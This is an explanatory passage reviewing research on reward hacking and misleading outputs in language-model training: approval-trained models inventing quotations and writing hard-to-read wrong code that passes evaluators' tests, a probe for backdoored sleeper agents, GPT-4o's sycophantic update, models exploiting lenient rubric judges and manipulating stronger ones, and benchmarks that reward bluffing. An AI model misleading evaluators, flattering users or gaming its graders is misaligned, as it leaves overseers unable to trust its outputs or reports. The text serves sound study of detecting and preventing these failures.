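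The evaluators also earned more for correct verdicts. On reading questions, a correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. On programs, a fully confident verdict earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at the next level of confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and an unsure verdict earned $2. If p is the chance that the verdict is right, full confidence pays 1 + 8p dollars on average, and the next level pays 2 + 2p. Full confidence therefore pays more whenever p is above one in six, which is always true for someone who picks the likelier verdict. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

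Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers directly. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding human approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, makes wrong answers more convincing.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The original model defended the wrong answer with loose reasoning about publishers' costs. The trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and a claim that open access would add $16 billion a year to the American economy. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics.

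The trained model also contradicted itself less. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more coherent, and their faulty steps were harder to see. In some cases the model quoted real text selectively, so even an evaluator who checked the quotation would have found it in the passage.

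In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Passing more of these tests did not mean the programs were closer to being correct. In one example, only the trained model's program got past the evaluator, though it passed 27 per cent of the benchmark's own tests and the original model's program passed 58 per cent.

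The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. Dividing a program into small named functions makes it easier to find the faulty part. The trained model used fewer of these functions and wrote more tangled loops and conditions, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of following the logic. The model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

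As with the robot hand, none of this requires that the model knew which answers were wrong.

### A detector that worked on planted flaws

A probe, a program that examines a model's internal state, might recognise wrong answers that people cannot. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built one for a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They recorded the model's internal activity on a few simple pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was a helpful AI. The difference in activity within the pairs gave them a direction in the model's internal numbers. They then measured how far the activity on a new piece of code pointed in that direction.

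Given one flawed and one sound program chosen at random from the sleeper agent's output, this probe ranked the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Wen and colleagues replaced the probe's simple direction with a small neural network and tuned its settings. The new probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves. They conclude that catching planted flaws is a poor test of whether a method will catch flaws that arise on their own.

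The difference may arise because the sleeper agent had two modes of behaviour and a trigger that switched between them, which gave the probe something to detect. An ordinary model may be in much the same internal state when it writes a wrong program as when it writes a right one. If so, no probe for deception could help, because the model would contain no sign of the error. The experiment does not show whether this is what happened.

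### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on Wen and colleagues' code. When they repeated the reading experiment, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time. A model given the passages should not have answered this way, so they checked its input.

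The code cut the text off after 482 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough to answer the question. In roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases they did not, so the model given only the shortened text had to guess on most questions.

The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was. In the effort model described earlier, this corresponds to an evaluator who sees none of the substance (v = 0), so all the effort goes into appearance.

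Chandna and colleagues then changed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also marked which quotations really came from the passage. With enough information for the model to answer correctly and for the reward model to judge the answers, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52 to 50 per cent.

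Since several things had changed at once, they also ran a version with the new model and prompts but with incomplete passages, as in the original study. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full passages accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. But they did not see reward hacking in this version either, so the original result also seems to depend on the particular model or prompts. However, they counted reward hacking only when true quality fell while the training reward rose. Under the broader definition used here, a rising reward with unchanged accuracy would also count.

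The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retested only one of the three setups because each run took eight expensive processors about three days. Their work therefore does not show that the original evaluators were less misled than Wen and colleagues reported. Those evaluators had three minutes with the passage in front of them, and the trained model's arguments misled them. The critique does undermine the claim that a standard form of RLHF caused this.

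The programming result has held up somewhat better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would explain some of the unreadable programs. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong forum version of their critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect. The main weakness of the programming result is the hand-built reward, which Wen and colleagues stated openly. A developer who rewarded programs for passing two easy tests would expect programs that pass easy tests. It is more informative that these programs also passed unseen tests that the evaluators wrote later.

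In the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues reply that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators do not have time to check long articles either. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they neither instructed the models to deceive people nor rewarded them for it. The critics answer that the original paper mentions none of these choices and presents its method as standard practice.

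The reply has some force. A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of an evaluator who cannot check, and it is useful to know that training against one produces arguments that also mislead people. But real evaluators can usually check a little. They may skim the passage or search it for a quotation, and even partial checking makes correct answers more likely to be rewarded. The experiment therefore probably overstates the effect for ordinary RLHF, and finding out by how much would require repeating it with human evaluators who have the full text.

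The short time limits may also have exaggerated the effect. Evaluators with an hour might have caught most of the invented quotations. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare more and less skilled evaluators. However, they note that anonymous users who vote on chatbots may spend only about a minute on each verdict.

### Agreement as a reward

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on feedback can encourage models to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems, where developers optimised for users' reactions instead of paid annotators' verdicts. The difference matters because annotators are instructed to look for errors, while a user who clicks thumbs-up may just be pleased.

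According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably sycophantic, so OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

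OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The standard test results were good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and the update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The case does show user approval misleading a developer about a model that hundreds of millions of people used, which no laboratory experiment could have shown.

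A mild preference among raters can produce a strong tendency in a model. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) analyse this amplification formally in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and a simplified example conveys the idea. A user states a mistaken belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. If raters prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time, the usual reward formula puts the agreeing answer ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the usual penalty for KL divergence from the original model, developers maximise

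average reward − c · KL

where c sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/c), where r is its reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

With a penalty of c = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 58. A model that agreed with the mistaken user 10 per cent of the time before training would agree about 86 per cent of the time afterwards, far more often than raters preferred it. With a heavier penalty, c = 1, the figure would be only 14 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real training seldom reaches the best solution, but the example shows why a bias that looks harmless in the ratings may become harmful after training.

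A sycophantic model need not have lost track of the facts. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and colleagues, who also built the simulated television shop, tried to measure whether a model's claims depend on what it appears to believe. They estimated the belief from the probability that the model gave to a statement when asked about it directly, and compared this with what it told the customer. Their index is

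1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. It is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly, and also if they always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would. It is close to 1 if the two have nothing to do with each other. The index rose after RLHF. Training on approval had apparently loosened the link between belief and claim, so that the model could hold the right answer and still tell the customer something more welcome. A probability is only a rough stand-in for belief, though, and the models were small.

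This result also bears on the failed probe. A detector can find a discrepancy if the model's internal numbers still encode the truth when its answer is wrong, but not if the model never had the information, as with most of the shortened passages. Wen and colleagues ran the probe on programs, where the model had usually received the whole problem, so missing text cannot fully explain the probe's failure.

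Newer models can also be persuasive when someone challenges them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at the Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they challenged it, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery. Evaluators normally expect to learn something by questioning an answer, but here the replies made the errors harder to pin down. Because the study examined a finished model, it cannot show whether training on approval caused this behaviour or whether the model learned it from how people argue in its training text.

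## Do automated judges and rubrics remove the problem?

Human raters are too slow and expensive for much of modern training. In one medical experiment described below, a model made five passes through 12,519 questions, writing 16 answers to each question every time, or about a million answers in total. AI judges make grading at this scale affordable, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that many developers treat the judges' verdicts as the truth or correct them only by rules of thumb.

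Rubrics address a different weakness. A judge who gives one overall score may be reacting to tone or length, whereas a rubric sets out what earns credit. The judge's yes-or-no decisions on the criteria give a score between 0 and 1:

score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together. The rubric gives 3 points for naming the dangerous interaction, 2 for advising a call to the doctor, 1 for plain language and 2 for not inventing a dose. A plainly worded answer that warns only that some medicines don't mix well and suggests asking a doctor earns 5 of the 8 points, or 0.63. If the judge accepts the vague warning as naming the interaction, the answer scores 1, even though the patient still doesn't know what the danger is.

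### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI measured how far training exploits mistakes like this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose verdicts were not used in training, then regraded the answers on the same rubrics.

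On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science, and it was too lenient more often than too strict. In science, it wrongly marked about 20 per cent of all criteria as met and 4 per cent as unmet.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. Their *exploitation rate* is

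(weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 per cent. The measure is conservative because a credit does not count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

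Training under the weak judge brought some real improvement at first. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about halfway through training, then slipped to 0.36 while the weak judge's score kept rising. The exploitation rate may have grown partly because the model had already made the easier real improvements, so a larger share of the new credits were mistaken.

The results were similar on HealthBench, a separate test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The original model scored 0.214. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. Under the strong judge, it ended at 0.316.

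### How judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had AI models explain and sort the mistakes in 53,447 credits that the whole panel had rejected. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only some of them. For example, an answer might name a drug interaction but leave out the symptoms to watch for, and still pass a criterion that requires both.

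In another 35 per cent, the judge credited the answer with something it hadn't stated. For example, a recommendation without a reason might pass a criterion that requires the reason. In the remaining 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of a specific claim. The vague warning about medicines that don't mix is an example of this.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking text against a rubric, not from a quirk of one model. The proportions are approximate because AI models also sorted the mistakes.

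### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward the worse answer if the rubric does not cover that answer's flaws. To separate this from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare answers from the original medical model and the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

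The rubric-free judges also rated each quality from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9 per cent rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead.

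During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met more of the criteria for including things (up from 28 to 43 per cent) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding things (down from 52 to 50 per cent). Safety disclaimers rose the most of any type, from 26 to 60 per cent, although the safety rating fell slightly.

Longer answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones. However, the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many of the "include this" criteria an answer met. The model may have started making more claims without becoming less accurate per claim.

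The rubric-free judges had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. Other instructions might have narrowed the original model's lead, but these seem reasonable for medical advice, where a patient may act on any false claim.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model on rubrics with more penalties, so their explanation is plausible but not proven. The HealthBench result also needs scrutiny, because HealthBench itself uses rubrics. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the strong judge rose by nearly half, yet the rubric-free judges rated its answers to those questions slightly below the original model's, at 4.41 against 4.64.

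The panel can also be wrong. On roughly 3,200 verdicts in each subject, its members scored between 79 and 81 against human experts on macro-F1, a measure of agreement on passes and fails where 100 is perfect. The strong training judge scored 80, so some of the credits counted as exploited under that judge may be the panel's mistakes. The experts graded only single criteria, so the finding that the original model's answers were better overall relies only on AI models' judgments.

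### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which flaw a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by planting the biases themselves. One AI judge graded each answer normally, while another added 0.5 to the score whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers recorded the two parts of the score separately, so they could see when the model began exploiting the bonus.

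Hacking began after 68 to 478 training steps, and tended to begin earlier when the feature was already common in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. In medical answers, blessing phrases had a ratio of 1.02 and took over by step 68, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.57 and took until step 460. If good answers already tend to have a feature, training for quality probably makes it more common, which gives the bonus more to reinforce. This pattern rests on only six cases, and they don't follow it exactly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) discusses predicting such exploits before training.

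The planted flaws made the models perform worse. Without a bonus, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score fell to 36.1. Such damage may not show up on a benchmark graded by another AI judge. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the one rewarded for self-praise did worst on a test of instruction following. Yet on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, it scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

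Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when hacking began, using training logs that did not separate the two parts of the score. The agent compared early and late answers and wrote small programs to count suspicious features, which helped it narrow down the step at which hacking started. The better version of the agent detected hacking in all six cases, and its estimate of the start was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined a few answers at fixed intervals, missed three of the six.

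Each run had a single planted bias with a yes-or-no bonus, and all runs used the same small model. The mistakes in the Scale AI study were spread over thousands of criteria, with no telltale phrase to count. An agent that can find self-praise may therefore have more trouble with a judge that accepts half of a two-part requirement.

### A signal for when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measure how probable these answers are under the same model with the rubric and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is

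(average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (the same average with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the answers fit the instructions that produced them. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If the gap stops closing while the training reward still rises, the model is probably learning to raise the judge's score in other ways.

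In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training reward did not indicate when the panel's score peaked, since under the weak judge the reward was highest at or near the end of training. In the medical runs under the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its peak on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the highest training reward left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below.

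The gap measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot reveal a fault that the rubric omits. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the original model.

### Dropping criteria at random

A model can exploit a rubric more easily if the same criteria earn credit at every training step. For instance, opening each answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy "well organised" on every question, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also largely from Scale AI, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. It uses the full rubric for evaluation.

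Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of the others. One meets a single extra criterion worth 4 points, and the other meets four extra criteria worth 1 point each. If training drops each criterion with probability one half, both keep an average lead of 2. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. If f is the chance of dropping a criterion, the variance of the lead is

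f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared weights)

which is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Noise of this kind may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as a proven mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on other sets of questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. When they kept all the criteria, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72 per cent. When they dropped about half the criteria, the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science.

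Dropout needed no extra judge calls and barely changed the full-rubric score on the training questions. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. The peaks were similar, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop would gain much less from dropout.

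Most of these results come from single runs, which is a serious weakness. Yang and colleagues repeated one setup, the medium-sized medical model with half the criteria dropped, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The run without dropout scored 23.2, so only one of the two runs showed an improvement. The 7-point gain in science is more than twice the 3.1-point gap between the repeated runs, but the smaller gains could be due to chance.

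A variant called block dropout removes criteria with similar wording together. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, ordinary dropout removes all three 12.5 per cent of the time, while block dropout removes all three half the time. Yang and colleagues report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain comes from the repeated setup, where the other pair of runs shows a loss of 1.1 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, an approach that could be combined with dropout.

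### Would better judges be enough?

AI judges are improving, and the Scale AI study suggests that this will reduce the problem but not remove it. The strong judge lowered the exploitation rate and cut the loss in rubric-free overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the rubric-free judges preferred the trained model only 37.6 per cent of the time. A judge that follows the rubric more faithfully will still miss what the rubric omits.

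A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its reliability in training. The weak judge's agreement with human experts was only about five points lower than the strong judge's, but far more of the new credits it gave were mistaken. A fixed correction for a judge's error rate is also unreliable, because training pushes the model toward answers the judge gets wrong.

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested judge strength more directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as their standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges reasoned before scoring, and others did not. Among the judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed reward hacking and let the models trained under them reach a higher peak in quality, but all of those models were hacking severely by the end.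 Adding rubrics made a 14-billion-parameter judge agree more closely with the standard but did not prevent the hacking.

The reasoning judges seemed to succeed at first. Models trained under them kept improving when scored by GPT-OSS-120B. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a model based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to manipulate the judge instead of helping the user. Its answers also fooled GPT-4.1, and they beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn about the trick, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

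Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker than both judges it fooled, so being more capable than the model it grades does not make a judge safe. The weaker model gets many thousands of attempts during training and needs to find only one trick that works repeatedly. The smaller judge that supervised this training had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, which may explain why the trick worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but not why it also worked on GPT-4.1.

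A judge that knows no more than the model may also reward its mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that AI judges, especially small ones, tended to approve answers when in doubt, and that they caught completely wrong answers more reliably than partly wrong ones. The study tested older models, but the problem is general. If a judge recognises none of the wrong answers, making the model more accurate earns no extra approval. If the judge shares a false belief with the model, as similar models may, it will reject the right answer and training will reinforce the mistake.

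A good rubric can supply some of the knowledge a judge lacks. A judge that knows little about pregnancy can still check whether an answer says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, because the criterion states the fact. A criterion that forbids medically incorrect statements gives it no such help. In the Scale AI study, criteria that required the judge to verify correctness made up only 3.6 per cent of the weight. Whoever writes the rubric must also know the facts. In that study, an automated system generated the rubrics from reference answers, so an error in a reference answer could become a criterion that even a perfect judge would enforce.

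## Do benchmarks and leaderboards reward bluffing?

Benchmarks with answer keys can still reward bluffing, because most of them give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". They do seem to avoid the trouble with AI judges. If a question asks what year somebody was born, the grader only has to compare two numbers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built an account of *hallucinations*, the plausible false statements that language models produce, around this scoring rule. They compare the models to students in an exam without negative marking. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns

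p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better whenever there is any chance of being right. A model that picks a date at random for a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 times, which is still better than zero.

The wrong guesses originate earlier, when a model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays do not, so it can know a birthday only if it has seen it. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this first stage should be at least about the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training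 could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but this will lower its score on most benchmarks.

Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, give credit for abstaining. Nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave none. The exception was WildBench, in which an AI judge scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a bluff may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

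### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead of the newer model. But when it answered, it was right only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the newer model. A user who cannot check the answers would get almost three times as many false ones from o4-mini.

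The newer model had abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly, so its lower accuracy does not mean it knew less. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, reports that the model overtook o4-mini once the instructions explained how the answers would be scored.

The comparison shows the incentive but not how strongly it affects developers. OpenAI released the more cautious model despite the lost points, and conceded in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Nobody in these studies trained the same model once for accuracy alone and once with a penalty for errors, which would be a more direct test.

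### A penalty that fits a confidence threshold

The usual remedy is negative marking. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs λ points. Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p)λ

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence t, the penalty must bring this average to zero at p = t. That gives

λ = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula and the later version both give 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2.

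Some school and university entrance exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, a practice they call an "open rubric", and that developers of existing benchmarks should adopt it. They doubt that separate tests for hallucination will achieve much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The researchers report accuracy and a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the error rates below.

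| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four based on net score. The questions in these runs did not mention the penalty. When the question stated that abstaining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1, Grok 4's net score without the safeguard rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. The models could evidently adjust their answers to the stakes to some extent.

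At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped slightly under an open rubric with no penalty. In that test, however, the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the result provides little evidence about whether abstaining improves scores.

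### When the grader misses errors

The penalty formula assumes that the grader catches every error. Four of the ten benchmarks in the survey used language models for at least some grading, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

Suppose the grader accepts a share f of wrong answers and gives them full credit. A wrong answer then earns 1 point with probability f and costs λ′ points otherwise. For its average cost to stay at the intended λ, the penalty on the detected errors has to satisfy

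(1 − f)λ′ − f = λ

and therefore

λ′ = (λ + f) / (1 − f)

Suppose a benchmark awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and is meant to deduct 3 for a wrong answer, so that a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. If the grader marks half of the wrong answers as correct, the penalty must rise to 3.5/0.5 = 7 to preserve that threshold. If the penalty stays at 3, a wrong answer loses only 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1 point on average, and a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. The penalty no longer deters guessing once the share of errors the grader misses reaches the intended confidence threshold, which is three-quarters for a penalty of 3.

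The right penalty also changes with the model. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, evaluators accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65 per cent afterwards. To achieve an intended penalty of 3, a developer would have had to set it at 5.8 before training and 10.4 afterwards. A penalty set only once, using the untrained model's answers, would have been too low to deter the trained model sufficiently.

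Raising the penalty can discourage correct answers if the grader sometimes rejects them. Suppose the penalty is 7 and the grader misses half of the errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of right answers. A right answer then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.2 points on average, and a wrong one still loses 3. Answering raises the expected score only above 94 per cent confidence, up from 75 per cent without wrongful rejections. At a wrongful rejection rate of 12.5 per cent, answering never raises the expected score, and the best policy is to decline every question. The value of a large penalty therefore depends on the grader's accuracy, and setting one requires estimating both error rates from answers whose correctness is already known. Random expert checks could provide some of the deterrence instead.

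### Benchmarks that penalise confident errors

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and abstentions leave it unchanged, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The best model at the launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, so it gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

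Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the October 2026 version, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version omits questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 probably understates the progress.

The models' ranking depends on whether wrong answers are penalised. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 per cent wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Ranking by accuracy alone would put Fable well ahead of Carbon, even though Fable gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

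Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is

wrong answers / (all answers that are not fully right)

so it measures how often a model bluffs when it lacks the right answer, not how often it is wrong. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy in April, 57 per cent, and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of the questions (86 per cent of the remaining 43). It led on knowledge but seldom admitted what it did not know.

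Kalai and colleagues wanted the main rankings to penalise wrong answers, and this has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's general index of model capability. According to the machine-learning researcher Raschka, accuracy on this test counts for 10 per cent of the index, and avoiding hallucinations for another 5 per cent. If both scores enter the index directly, a model that knows half of the answers and declines the rest gains from one more guess only if that guess is more likely right than wrong. But these weights are small, and a model that loses points by guessing can make them up on the other tests.

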